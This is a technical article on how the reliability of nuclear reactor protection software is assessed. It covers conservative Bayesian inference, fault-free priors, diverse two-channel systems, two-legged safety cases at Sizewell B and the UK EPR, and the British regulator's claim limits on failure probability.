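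The question came from Sizewell B. Bishop and colleagues write that the primary protection system was originally required to have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the plant's safety case then showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Some people seem to have reasoned that reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 let them treat 1 in 1,000 as the true figure. According to the formula, this required 99.91% confidence in 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues also report that the statistically representative tests were run after the reactor was licensed, which would explain why the earlier study group recorded complaints that such tests were missing.

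Testing improves the bound quickly at first, since a single success rules out a system that always fails. The worst case after n successes puts the doubt at some pfd z, high enough to matter but low enough to have survived the tests:

chance of failure ≤ the largest value, over all z, of [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿy + x(1 − z)ⁿz] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ].

For an expert with 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

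| Failure-free tests | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 99 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,080 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,770 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,640 |
| any number | never better than 1 in 10,000 |

Four tests provide almost no evidence, so the support for 1 in 1,000 in the second row comes almost entirely from the expert's initial 99% confidence. The expert said only that the pfd is probably below 1 in 10,000, which gives no reason to think it is far below, and the last row reflects that omission.

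The expert could add a second, stronger claim, but people are poor at judging very small probabilities. Bishop and colleagues thought that experts would be more comfortable judging whether a simple, carefully verified system might have no faults.

### A chance that the software has no faults

*Conservative Bayesian inference* extends this reasoning. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence can support, considers every prior distribution consistent with them, updates each with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer.

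Suppose the assessor gives a probability t that the software has no faults and says nothing about the remaining 1 − t. The system then passes n tests, and the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the pfd is no higher than b. Fault-free software passes every test. Software with a pfd of p passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The remaining belief does most harm if it lies just above b, because such software breaks the bound and yet has the best chance of passing among all software that does. Bayes' rule then gives

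confidence ≥ t / [t + (1 − t)(1 − b)ⁿ].

With t = 0.7 and b = 1 in 10,000, the assessor's confidence starts at 70% and reaches 99% after about 37,500 tests. The next table gives the number of tests for other starting beliefs.

| Belief that the software has no faults | Tests for 99% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Tests for 99% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | no number is enough | no number is enough |
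| 10% | 6,789 | 67,921 |
| 50% | 4,593 | 45,949 |
| 70% | 3,746 | 37,477 |
| 90% | 2,397 | 23,978 |
| 99% | none | none |

The top row is consistent with the classical calculation, which needs 46,050 tests for 1 in 10,000 and no prior belief. Bayesian confidence is the probability that this particular system is adequate, and nobody can calculate that without some starting belief. An assessor with t = 0 who rules nothing else out has to allow for a starting belief that the pfd is certainly just above the bound, and no test result could change that belief. When t is 50%, the two methods need almost the same number of tests.

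### One channel that may be fault-free

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use the same kind of belief for a system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The idea also came from Sizewell B. A claim that the software had no faults might be credible for the much simpler secondary system, the kind of channel they call "possibly perfect", though it would not be plausible for the primary system.

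Let pA be the pfd of the complex channel A, and pB the chance that the simple channel B has any design fault. The system can fail only if A fails on the demand and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty B, namely that it fails whenever A does. This gives

system pfd ≤ pA × pB.

The second factor here, pB, concerns whether channel B has any fault, which does not depend on the particular demand. Once the assessor knows pA and pB, a failure of A on one demand therefore does not change the probability that B has a fault. Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because some demands are difficult for both programs, and a failure of A suggests that the demand is one of them.

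Assessors do not know these two probabilities, however, and their doubts about them may be connected. If the designers of A misread the safety requirements, the designers of B may have done the same. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability C that the channels share a flaw, and assume that a system with a shared flaw always fails:

system pfd ≤ C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB. They thought that C could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million but suggested 1 in 100,000 to be safe. A textbook chapter, *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, works through an example with that value of C and 1 in 1,000 for both PA and PB. The result is 1.1 in 100,000.

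Nearly all of that total is C, so we do not need to be so nearly certain that channel B is fault-free. At 99% confidence that B has no faults, the bound is 2 in 100,000, and at 90% it is 1.1 in 10,000. But even complete confidence in B cannot bring the bound below C. If C is 1 in 100,000, nobody could defend the figure of 1 in 10 million that comes from multiplying the two requirements at Sizewell B.

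"No faults" is a strong claim even for a simple channel. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax it to "quasi-perfect", which allows B a tiny nonzero pfd. This raises the bound only slightly, by at most the value of that pfd.

### What could justify the belief

The result now depends entirely on t. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) chose the figure of 70% to illustrate a reactor protection system and did not derive it from evidence. A 70% belief is strong, given that Brookhaven's network estimated an average of six remaining faults in a fairly small safety system.

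Tests alone cannot supply t. A program that fails on 1 demand in a billion has a 99.996% chance of passing 37,477 tests, so passing them hardly distinguishes it from a program with no faults. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (2016), examines the development process and formal proof as further sources of evidence. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems, but a long record without failures does not show that those systems were fault-free either.

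Proof is the most promising source because it covers every input at once. In *formal verification*, somebody writes a mathematical specification and a proof that the program satisfies it, and a proof checker confirms each step. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) presents the probability of fault-freeness as a way to connect proof, which concerns correctness, to the reliability figures that a safety case needs. It also lists what can go wrong in a verification and proposes relative weights for these hazards.

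Formal proof used to be too expensive for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI has now greatly reduced the labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal methods firm Theorem in which the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines. They apply to the compiled code that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

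According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. This is narrower than proving that software has no faults. Protection software could meet the no-crash standard and still fail to trip the reactor, so it needs a proof that it orders a trip in time in every dangerous condition. Such a proof becomes more realistic as proofs get cheaper to produce, particularly for a simple second channel, but engineers still have to specify the dangerous conditions.

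Even a complete proof of that kind would leave several doubts:

- The specification may be wrong or incomplete. In the slides *Logic and Epistemology*, Rushby uses a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 as an example of software that was correct but imperfect.
- Software beneath the proved program may be faulty. The author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* bombarded a verified version of the compression library zlib with unusual inputs, and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof.
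- The real processor may differ from the model, or may break.
- The plant may differ from the engineers' model of it.

An assessor can get a value for t by adding up these doubts and subtracting the total from 100%. Suppose the assessor allows 5% for an error in the specification, 1% for the proof tools and underlying software, and 2% for the models of the processor and the plant. Then t is at least 92%, and 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 requires about 21,500 tests. A good proof could therefore cut the testing by more than half. It could replace testing altogether at this confidence level only if the total doubt were no more than 1%.

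### When the tests may not be independent

That saving assumes the tests can reveal whatever the proof missed. If the test oracle shares an error with the specification, or the tests are too easy, a thousand passed tests may provide little more evidence than one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, include such doubts in the calculation. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd p and the chance λ that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The tests are independent if λ equals p, while a higher λ means that failures tend to cluster, and so do successes. If λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so the chance of passing all n tests is 1 − p, however large n is.

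In one example, three assessors have prior distributions with the same average pfd of 1 in 10,000. Each assigns a 5% probability to test results clustering and another 5% to results alternating more than chance would produce. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessors' worst-case confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 rises, then falls towards zero. It falls because any pfd above zero should eventually produce a failure, so a very long run of successes is more easily explained by tests that could not have failed. The possibility of alternating results has no noticeable effect.

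A chance of fault-freeness prevents the collapse, because fault-free software also explains an endless run of successes. In the reactor example, the assessor is 70% confident that the system has no faults and wants to support a pfd of 1 in 10,000. If d is the doubt that results cluster, then after n successes

confidence ≥ t / [t + (1 − t − d)(1 − b)ⁿ + d(1 − b)].

Confidence now rises with every success, but only towards a ceiling of t / [t + d(1 − b)]. With t = 0.7, the ceiling is 93.3% for a doubt d of 5% and 98.6% for a doubt of 1%. The assessor can reach 99% confidence only if d is below about 0.7%.

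Salako and Zhao also calculate what 100,000 failure-free tests support at 99% confidence. Without any doubt about independence, the bound is 3.7 in 100,000. The formula shows how abruptly it deteriorates:

| Doubt that results cluster | Bound on the pfd after 100,000 tests |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 26,700 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 20,200 |
| 0.7% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1% | 3 in 10 |

Between the last two rows, the doubt becomes too large to disregard at 99% confidence. Beyond that point, the assessor has to allow for the possibility that the whole campaign amounted to a single test.

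The same arithmetic applies to the proof example. If the 5% doubt about the specification also affects the oracle, confidence cannot exceed about 95%, whether the testers run 20,000 tests or 20 million. An oracle that checks test results against the simulated reactor's safety limits instead of the specification would help more than extra tests.

A few failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out λ = 1. This is of little use for a protection system, whose supplier has to correct any fault that testing reveals. But testers could get part of the benefit by putting a deliberately faulty version of the program through the same tests. If the oracle reports that version's failures, the tests can detect at least some failures.

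### Are the bounds too pessimistic to use?

Hardly any assessor would believe a bound of 3 in 10 after 100,000 successes. Bishop and colleagues themselves concluded that the bound x + y − xy, without test results, was too conservative to be of practical interest.

Salako and Muhammad measured the drawback of caution in November 2025. Their method considers every prior that fits the assessor's beliefs and finds the lowest chance of future success that Bayesian inference gives under any of them. In one example, the assessor's beliefs agree with the uniform prior but specify only the probabilities of three pfd ranges: up to 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The goal is a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands.

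| Failures in testing | Tests needed with the full uniform prior | Tests needed with only three ranges stated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If testing produces no failures, an assessor who doesn't specify how belief is spread within each range needs ten times as much testing as one who does. If the assessor raises the boundary from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000, then after a single failure no number of later successes can meet the goal.

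Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that such results are too conservative. They argue that the method can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's beliefs and the test results allow, so a bad answer means that the evidence has not ruled out a bad system. This argument is logically sound. An assessor who does not believe the worst case presumably has a reason, and can state it as a further belief and defend it. As the assessor adds ranges, the answer approaches the one from a full prior. Zhao suggests that very conservative results can also serve as a warning to engineers and regulators about claims that rest on looser reasoning.

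In practice, assessors may add whatever belief produces the figure they need. But a regulator can see that belief, and challenging it is easier than challenging the many probability tables in a network.

The method is also more pessimistic for some reliability measures than for others. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one measure is generally not the worst for another, so assessors have to repeat the calculation for each. An assessor with t = 0.7 needs 37,477 tests for 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000, as a licensing claim might require. With the same t, a risk analyst who needs only the probability of failure on the next demand can use 1 in 10,000 in the PSA after about 1,400 tests, even in the worst case. The uniform prior would require 9,998. With t = 0.1, however, the analyst would need about 11,000, so in a risk model the cautious method requires fewer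 tests than the uniform prior only if the assessor can defend a substantial probability that the software has no faults.

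## Combining production quality with independent checks

An assessor who wants to start from a 70% or 90% belief that a program has no faults needs reasons besides test results. British safety cases group these reasons under two headings, which engineers call the two legs of the case. *Production excellence* shows that the supplier specified, built and tested the system to a high standard. *Independent confidence building measures* are checks on the finished system by people independent of the supplier.

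### What each leg contains

ONR expects production excellence at every stage from the first specification to the commissioned system. The supplier should follow current software standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not write the specification or the design should validate the result.

Few suppliers meet every requirement. When an assessment finds a gap, the operator needs a *compensating activity* that addresses that specific gap. For example, if a supplier kept no records of its code reviews, the operator might pay for an analysis of the source code.

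The independent team then examines the final software, the process that produced it (including whether the specification was adequate) and the supplier's test programme. It normally starts only after the supplier has finished its own testing and any compensating work. If a technique serves as both a compensating activity and an independent check, ONR wants the two uses to differ, for instance in the analysis tools they use. Otherwise one analysis would count twice, and anything the tool missed would weaken both legs.

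More strength in one leg can reduce what ONR asks of the other, "but both legs need to be sound". Good production is not enough alone because, as Guerra and Sheridan note, assessors often cannot justify any link between the techniques a standard prescribes and the resulting failure rate. Independent checks cannot make up for a haphazard process either. Without version control, nobody can be sure that the code the team analysed is the code in the plant. Because no analysis or test covers everything, confidence in the rest depends on how carefully the supplier worked.

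### Static analysis at Sizewell B

The inspectorate's demands for the computer-based primary protection system at Sizewell B included both excellence of production and independent design assessment, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Sizewell B*. Betts and Welbourne (1992) report in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* that Nuclear Electric carried out its own extensive reviews and analysis of Westinghouse's software.

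Part of that work was the static analysis that Ward describes, which used a set of tools called MALPAS. It was retrospective, meaning that the analysts worked on code that already existed. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report for the UK EPR, lists three kinds of MALPAS check:

- Integrity checks look for invalid uses of the programming language.
- Semantic analysis works out what each piece of code does, so that analysts can compare it with the specification.
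- Compliance analysis generates the statements that somebody must prove to show that the code meets its specification.

Suppose the specification requires a trip when pressure reaches the set point, but the code trips only when pressure exceeds it. Semantic analysis would expose the difference, but random tests might never find it, because they would have to hold the pressure exactly at the set point. Tests are better for checking other things, such as whether the real equipment responds in time.

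Analysing source code cannot reveal errors that a compiler may introduce when translating it into the machine code that the processor runs. At Sizewell B, this machine code was stored in memory chips called PROMs. In 1992, two Nuclear Electric engineers, Pavey and Winsborrow, presented a paper on demonstrating that source code and PROM contents are equivalent. In such a comparison, analysts translate both into a common mathematical notation and show that they compute the same results.

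That step meant that conclusions about the source also applied to the installed program, so the static analysis no longer depended on the compiler having worked correctly. The dynamic tests had never depended on this, since they ran the compiled program. But neither the static analysis nor the comparison could show that the specification was right.

### The plan for the UK EPR

The UK EPR report planned the same arrangement for a protection system with a claimed pfd of 1 in 10,000. EDF and AREVA listed 14 independent measures. Ten were reviews or observation of the supplier's work, such as witnessing its validation tests. The other four were static analysis, compiler validation, statistical testing and on-site commissioning tests, which examined the product more directly. The report required compensating activities to differ from the independent measures but did not specify them, because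 they depend on which gaps the assessment finds.

The supplier's tools generate the application code from diagrams of the protection functions. This avoids hand-coding errors, but any mistake in a diagram is reproduced in the code. If the static analysts also treat the diagrams as the specification, comparing the code with them won't reveal the mistake, because the two will match.

The plan included less checking for systems with weaker reliability claims. A second computer system had a claimed pfd of 1 in 100. EDF and AREVA estimated that analysing all its software would take many tens of person-years, and judged this not reasonably practicable. They proposed instead to review samples of the most important code and run 500 tests based on realistic plant events. If these tests followed the operational profile and none failed, they would support a pfd of about 1 in 109 at 99% confidence.

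The regulator ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) listed the scope of the protection system's independent checks among the issues to settle before safety-related construction could begin. ONR later accepted the plans and closed the issue while much of the detailed design did not yet exist. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to analyse Hinkley Point C's protection software with MALPAS before fuel loading. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that Atkins expected the analysis to be the largest formal proof completed with the MALPAS tools.

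### How much a second argument should add

The usual reason for using two argument legs resembles the reason for using two protection systems. A weakness in one is unlikely to matter if the other does not share it. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) turned this idea into a calculation in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

Take an argument from statistical testing. Let a be the doubt that remains if its assumptions are true, and p the chance that they are false. If false assumptions make the argument worthless, then

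doubt in the claim ≤ a(1 − p) + p.

With a and p both at 10%, the doubt is 19%. More tests reduce a, but the doubt can never fall below p.

Now add a proof that the program meets its specification. Suppose the proof settles the matter if its own assumptions hold, and they too have a 10% chance of being false. The claim is then in doubt only if the proof's assumptions are false, so

doubt ≤ a × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both sets are false).

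If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the doubt falls to 1.9%. If one misunderstanding always makes both sets false, the tests leave the doubt at 10%, the same as for the proof alone. If there is a 5% chance that both sets are false, the doubt is 5.5%.

Independence is hard to believe here, because someone who discovers that the tests misrepresented the plant has reason to suspect the specification as well. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physicists' measurements of constants such as the speed of light. Many separate groups had checked one another's work for over a century but were still overconfident about their accuracy.

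### A network for testing and verification

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied the problem using a Bayesian network with six nodes. The nodes are the pfd, whether the specification is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, the test result, the verification result, and the decision to accept the claim that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. Arrows run from the specification to the pfd and to the oracle, because a wrong specification makes a bad system and a bad oracle more likely.

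The main assumptions are these:

- The tests follow the operational profile perfectly.
- A correct oracle detects every failure, and an incorrect one detects none.
- Against a correct specification, verification usually passes fault-free software and rejects faulty software, with small chances of error.
- Against an incorrect specification, verification passes everything.

The second and fourth assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. In the most encouraging example, an expert has 65% confidence in the specification and 50% in the oracle. The system passes verification and 4,602 tests. Either result alone leaves about 12% doubt in the claim, and together they leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the arguments were independent, would give 1.4%.

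Even this gain depends on a favourable assumption. The paper describes the doubts about the specification and the oracle as positively related, but its figures make them negatively related. The example uses a 10% chance that both are wrong, while independence would give 35% × 50%, or 17.5%. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same example with other values.

| Relation between the two doubts | Chance that both are wrong | Doubt after testing | Doubt after verification | Doubt after both |
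|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (the published figures) | 10% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 4.5% |
| Independent | 17.5% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 6.9% |
| Positive | 25% | 12.9% | 12.0% | 9.1% |

With a positive relation, which is the likely one in practice, the second argument removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the specification and the oracle are both wrong, which accounts for about 4.0 of the 4.5 percentage points in the published example. Running ten times as many tests would raise the doubt slightly, to 4.7%.

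### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a successful verification makes the claim less believable. In one of their settings, the expert is 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle. Suppose one misunderstanding would make both wrong, so they are always right or wrong together. Among 1,000 systems that fit these beliefs, both would be right in 800 and wrong in 200.

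1. In 800 of them the specification and oracle are right. Half of these systems have no faults, and the other half have pfds averaging 1 in 1,000.
2. In the remaining 200 both are wrong. Of these, 59 have a pfd above 1 in 1,000.
3. All the systems undergo 4,602 tests. The 400 fault-free systems with a good oracle pass, as do about 71 of the faulty ones, nearly all with pfds low enough to satisfy the claim. The 200 with a bad oracle all pass. That leaves 671 systems, and the 59 bad ones make up 8.8% of them.
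4. Verification follows. It rejects 40 of the fault-free systems by mistake and 64 of the 71 faulty ones, but none of the 200 with a wrong specification. That leaves 567 systems, and the same 59 now make up 10.4%.

Verification has removed 104 systems, almost all of which met the claim, and none of the dangerous ones. An assessor who learns that a system passed should therefore be slightly less confident than before. Very long test runs can also reduce confidence, though by less, because they eliminate systems whose pfds are tiny but not zero.

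Littlewood and Wright consider a perfect link between specification and oracle unbelievable, but the effect can occur without one. In this example, it begins when the chance that a wrong specification leads to a wrong oracle reaches 70%. That seems quite possible if the testers derive the oracle from the specification.

In another of the paper's examples, which is much less realistic, the expert is 99.96% confident in the claim after 10,006 tests, and a successful verification reduces this to 96.7%. Before the verification, the expert is almost certain that the specification is right but gives the software only about a 1% chance of being fault-free. A pass is therefore very surprising unless the specification is wrong, so the expert's doubt about the specification rises from 0.03% to nearly 4%.

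A numerical search found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence, though in one case the tests barely raised it. Littlewood and Wright do not say whether real experts would hold beliefs that produce the stranger results. They had not expected these results when they built the network, and they warn against trusting the output of larger networks that nobody has analysed in this way.

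The result depends heavily on the pessimistic treatment of wrong specifications. If verification exposed even a quarter of them in the example of 1,000 systems, a pass would raise confidence again. ONR therefore has good reason to have the independent team examine the specification itself, since proving that the code conforms to it does not reduce the largest shared doubt.

### Faults found late

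When an independent check finds faults, the supplier can correct them. But every earlier check missed those faults, which is evidence that the supplier's process may also have left others that nobody has found.

Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the process was good. The number of faults follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of two after a good process and 20 after a poor one. The independent team has a 50% chance of finding each fault. Before the team starts, the assessor expects 5.6 faults. The team then finds six, and the supplier corrects them all perfectly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the process was poor is now 97%, and the assessor should expect nearly ten more faults. If the team had found none, the assessor should have expected about one.

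A reliability growth model would count the six repairs as progress. ONR's guidance is closer to the Bayesian calculation, because it requires more than correction if the independent measures reveal a significant number of faults. The operator must re-examine the production process to establish that similar errors have not occurred elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. In the UK EPR plan, a "sentencing board" evaluates each finding and recommends a response. Such a board would also need to look for patterns across findings.

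This rule gives an operator a reason to prefer checks that find little. ONR's guidance partly guards against this. The operator must show that a technique is adequate before using it, and should plan the independent measures at the start of the project. For the most important systems, people who did not carry out the checks must also justify the choice. Atkins's contract for Hinkley Point C accordingly begins with a trial analysis to demonstrate the method.

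### No agreed route to a number

The main criticism of the two-legged approach is that it has no agreed rule for turning this evidence into a pfd. Two competent assessors could read the same audits, analyses and test results and support figures differing by a factor of ten, and nothing in the procedure would show which was right. Bloomfield and Littlewood say that finding values for the quantities in even their simple formulas is a "huge difficulty".

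ONR does not claim to have such a rule. It expects the case for software to consist mainly of deterministic evidence, such as compliance with standards and code analysis, supported by statistical testing where appropriate. Inspectors then judge whether the production evidence, compensating activities and independent checks are together strong enough for the operator's proposed number. For example, a claim of 1 in 100 might be acceptable if the operator has rigorously applied all the techniques for SIL 1 and a suitable selection of those for SIL 2.

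This is a reasonable way to decide whether to accept a system, because a formula with invented inputs would only hide the judgement. Statistical testing also requires judgement. After 4,602 successful tests, Littlewood and Wright's expert still had 12% doubt rather than the usual 1%, mainly because the test oracle might be wrong.

The answer is less satisfactory for risk analysis, where analysts multiply the accepted figure by others as if it were a measurement. The consultants who reviewed the field for ONR recommended new guidance on how independent checks can support best estimates for software.

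## Limits that regulators set on reliability claims

The two-legged approach leaves the final number to judgement, and an optimistic judgement can make a plant look safer than it is. Regulators reduce this danger by setting *claim limits*. A claim limit is the lowest failure probability that a regulator will accept as a claim for a kind of system, however good the evidence. In Britain, the limit for a single computer-based safety system is a pfd of 1 in 10,000.

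### The British rules

ONR sets out its limits in its guide for inspectors. It published the seventh issue in December 2023, with no technical changes from the sixth, and scheduled the next major review for December 2026.

An operator must justify any claim that equipment containing software has a pfd below about 0.3 (three failures in ten demands), normally through production excellence and independent checks. ONR chose this threshold so that a claim of about 0.1, the weakest that IEC 61508 covers, would clearly need a full justification.

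The limit on stronger claims depends on the system's safety class. All the figures in the table are at 95 to 99% confidence. ONR applies the same numbers, as dangerous failures per year, to control systems that run continuously.

| Safety class | Development methods ONR expects at first | pfd ONR initially accepts | Best pfd an operator can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
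| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

In classes 2 and 3, an operator with better evidence can claim tenfold better reliability. To claim 1 in 1,000 for a class 2 system, for example, the operator needs a hardware analysis that reaches that figure and a strong overall case for the software. Better evidence does not raise the limit for class 1, which is 1 in 10,000 even though ONR's band for that class nominally extends to 1 in 100,000.

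ONR allows minor control systems a combined claim of no better than about 1 in 10 in any one sequence of events, because they may share software or a design error. If the operator needs a better figure, inspectors consider whether it should justify each one as a safety system. Without this rule, an operator could try to get round the other limits by combining small claims. For example, if a plant fault occurs once a year, three minor control systems might each be able to stop it from causing a demand on the protection system. At a pfd of 0.3 each, none of them needs a full justification. Multiplied together, the three figures give 0.027, so the protection system would appear to face this demand only once in 37 years, and the operator might argue that a lower class of protection system is good enough.

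The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software likewise forbids operators to use four systems with pfds of 1 in 10 in place of one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000. At 99% confidence, the claims for the four systems would need 176 failure-free tests, 44 for each, compared with 46,050 for the single system. But if one in ten of each system's failures has a cause that disables all four, they will fail together on about 1 in 100 demands.

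### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from

The limit dates from 1991, when the inspectorate judged that software could support claims no stronger than 1 in 10,000, partly because formal methods were not yet ready for industrial use. According to the 1998 study group of Littlewood and colleagues, the British nuclear industry already had a limit of 1 in 100,000 on claims for any system with identical redundant channels.

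The time needed for testing explains the rough size of this limit but not its exact value. At Sizewell B's rate of five minutes a test, testing to support a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence takes about 160 days on one rig, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 takes 4.4 years. The study group thought that testing might justify about 1 in 10,000, at considerable expense, and that figures orders of magnitude better were completely infeasible. But the number of tests needed rises steadily as the claimed pfd falls, with no jump at 1 in 10,000, and ten rigs could complete the tests for 1 in 100,000 in the same 160 days.

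The inspectorate's limit was a judgement about how far good engineering and thorough checking could reduce doubt about design faults, not a figure calculated from tests. The conditions it attached to a claim of 1 in 10,000 mostly concerned engineering, such as recognised standards, a correct specification, independent verification and control over changes. Dynamic testing was only one part of the independent assessment, and according to the study group's account, no test method was yet well enough established to determine a reliability figure.

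The limit has stayed in place partly because of precedent. ONR now cites four documents to support it: a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear standard IEC 61226, the Task Force's common position and the 1998 study. But the Task Force, which includes ONR, based its own figure on nuclear standards, including IEC 61226, and the study group reported the judgement of ONR's predecessor. The four documents therefore support the limit much less than four independent findings would.

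The limit applies to the reliability people can demonstrate before a system enters service, and the software's actual reliability may be much higher. The study group accepted that years of operation in hundreds of aircraft had shown some aircraft software to be very reliable, but regulators have to decide before they have such a record.

Both regulatory documents leave open the possibility of a stronger claim. The Task Force requires "extreme caution" for any claim below 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system. ONR accepts that advances in software engineering might support a lower figure. The inspectorate's point about formal methods is weaker than it was in 1991 because AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but a proof still leaves doubt about the specification.

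### Why the second system should be simple hardware

Some plants need a combined pfd below 1 in 10,000 because a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. For these plants, ONR expects a second safety system built from simple hardware, like the one that supplied most of the claimed reliability at Sizewell B. A programmable logic chip would not normally qualify, since ONR treats it like software. This fits the study group's argument that assessors can believe that a back-up is free of some kinds of design fault, such as algorithm errors, only if it is very simple.

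If either of two systems, A and B, can shut the reactor down, then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

If two protection systems, A and B, are both computer-based and each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, their combined pfd depends entirely on how B performs on the demands on which A fails.

| Chance that B fails when A has failed | Combined pfd |
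|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent failures) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

The Task Force points out that the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) for the two systems combined could be anything from zero up to the pfd of the more reliable system. The study group suggested a rule of thumb, based on Knight and Leveson's experiments, that diverse software improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. By that rule, the combined pfd is about 1 in 100,000, and multiplying the two systems' pfds overstates the pair's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

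To make shared failures less likely, the Task Force particularly recommends giving the two systems different functions. For example, one might trip the reactor on high temperature and the other on high pressure. But much of the benefit can disappear if both run the same operating system or rely on the same model of smart sensor. The Task Force also insists that each system be good in its own right, so an operator cannot use diversity to make up for weak evidence about either one.

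ONR treats a pair of computer-based systems as a special case rather than ruling it out completely. Each system must meet the full requirements, and an independent assessor must examine everything that could make both fail together. Despite significant research, ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can demonstrate that two complex computer-based systems fail independently. The Task Force only recommends that operators consider a simple second system without computers. Most of its members support such recommendations, but not every member applies all of them.

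### How other countries treat the number

The Task Force's eleven members, who come from nine countries, agreed unanimously on the warning about claims below 1 in 10,000. However, the chapter on reliability applies only to computer-based systems that have a numerical target, so a country that sets no such targets can accept the common position without using the figure. The document is not a regulation and does not replace national policy.

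Finland's regulator, STUK, is a member. The warning concerns a single software-based system, so a member country can still require 1 in 100,000 for reactor shutdown as a whole, provided different systems share the task. The US NRC has regularly attended meetings since 2009. It publishes the common position as a technical reference for improving its own guidance, but does not endorse it for regulatory use. No French organisation is a member.

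Littlewood and colleagues report what members of the study group learned about French licensing on a visit in June 1996. Licensing relied mainly on deterministic arguments, for example that the protection system could tolerate any single failure. Risk analyses supplemented these arguments but did not cover software. The electricity company EDF had convinced the regulator's technical advisers that nobody could produce a meaningful reliability figure for safety software. French and Belgian authorities also thought it harmful to reduce safety assessment to probability calculations when there was no standard way of doing them.

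EDF still had to assume a failure probability when it examined how sensitive the plant's risk was to failures of the protection system. It assumed 1 in 100,000 for the hardware alone and 2 in 100,000 with software included. The software's share was therefore 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the British limit. EDF assumed this figure only for a sensitivity study, but its use shows how hard it is to analyse risk without assigning software a failure probability.

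The study group also calculated the pfds implied by the French safety arrangements, using the middle of each range of event frequencies and a target of one unprotected event in a million years.

| Events | Frequency at the middle of the range | Protection | Implied pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent | 1 in 10 years | Main system or back-up | 1 in 100,000 |
| Rarer | 1 in 1,000 years | Main system alone | 1 in 1,000 |

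French regulators set no numerical limit on reliability claims, but France depended on its main computer-based system for about the same reliability as was claimed for the one at Sizewell B.

The back-up systems were less alike. EDF first decided to add one at the Paluel plant in 1982, when an analysis showed that sensors and actuators were failing too often for the reactor trip to meet its target of 1 in 100,000. The back-up in the later N4 reactors was a computer-based German control system that nobody had used in a nuclear plant before or qualified for the highest class of safety function. Under its present guidance, ONR would expect a back-up to use simple hardware or have a special justification. When EDF and AREVA later proposed the EPR for Britain, they claimed a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for its protection system, which is the British limit.

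### Cautious figures in risk analysis

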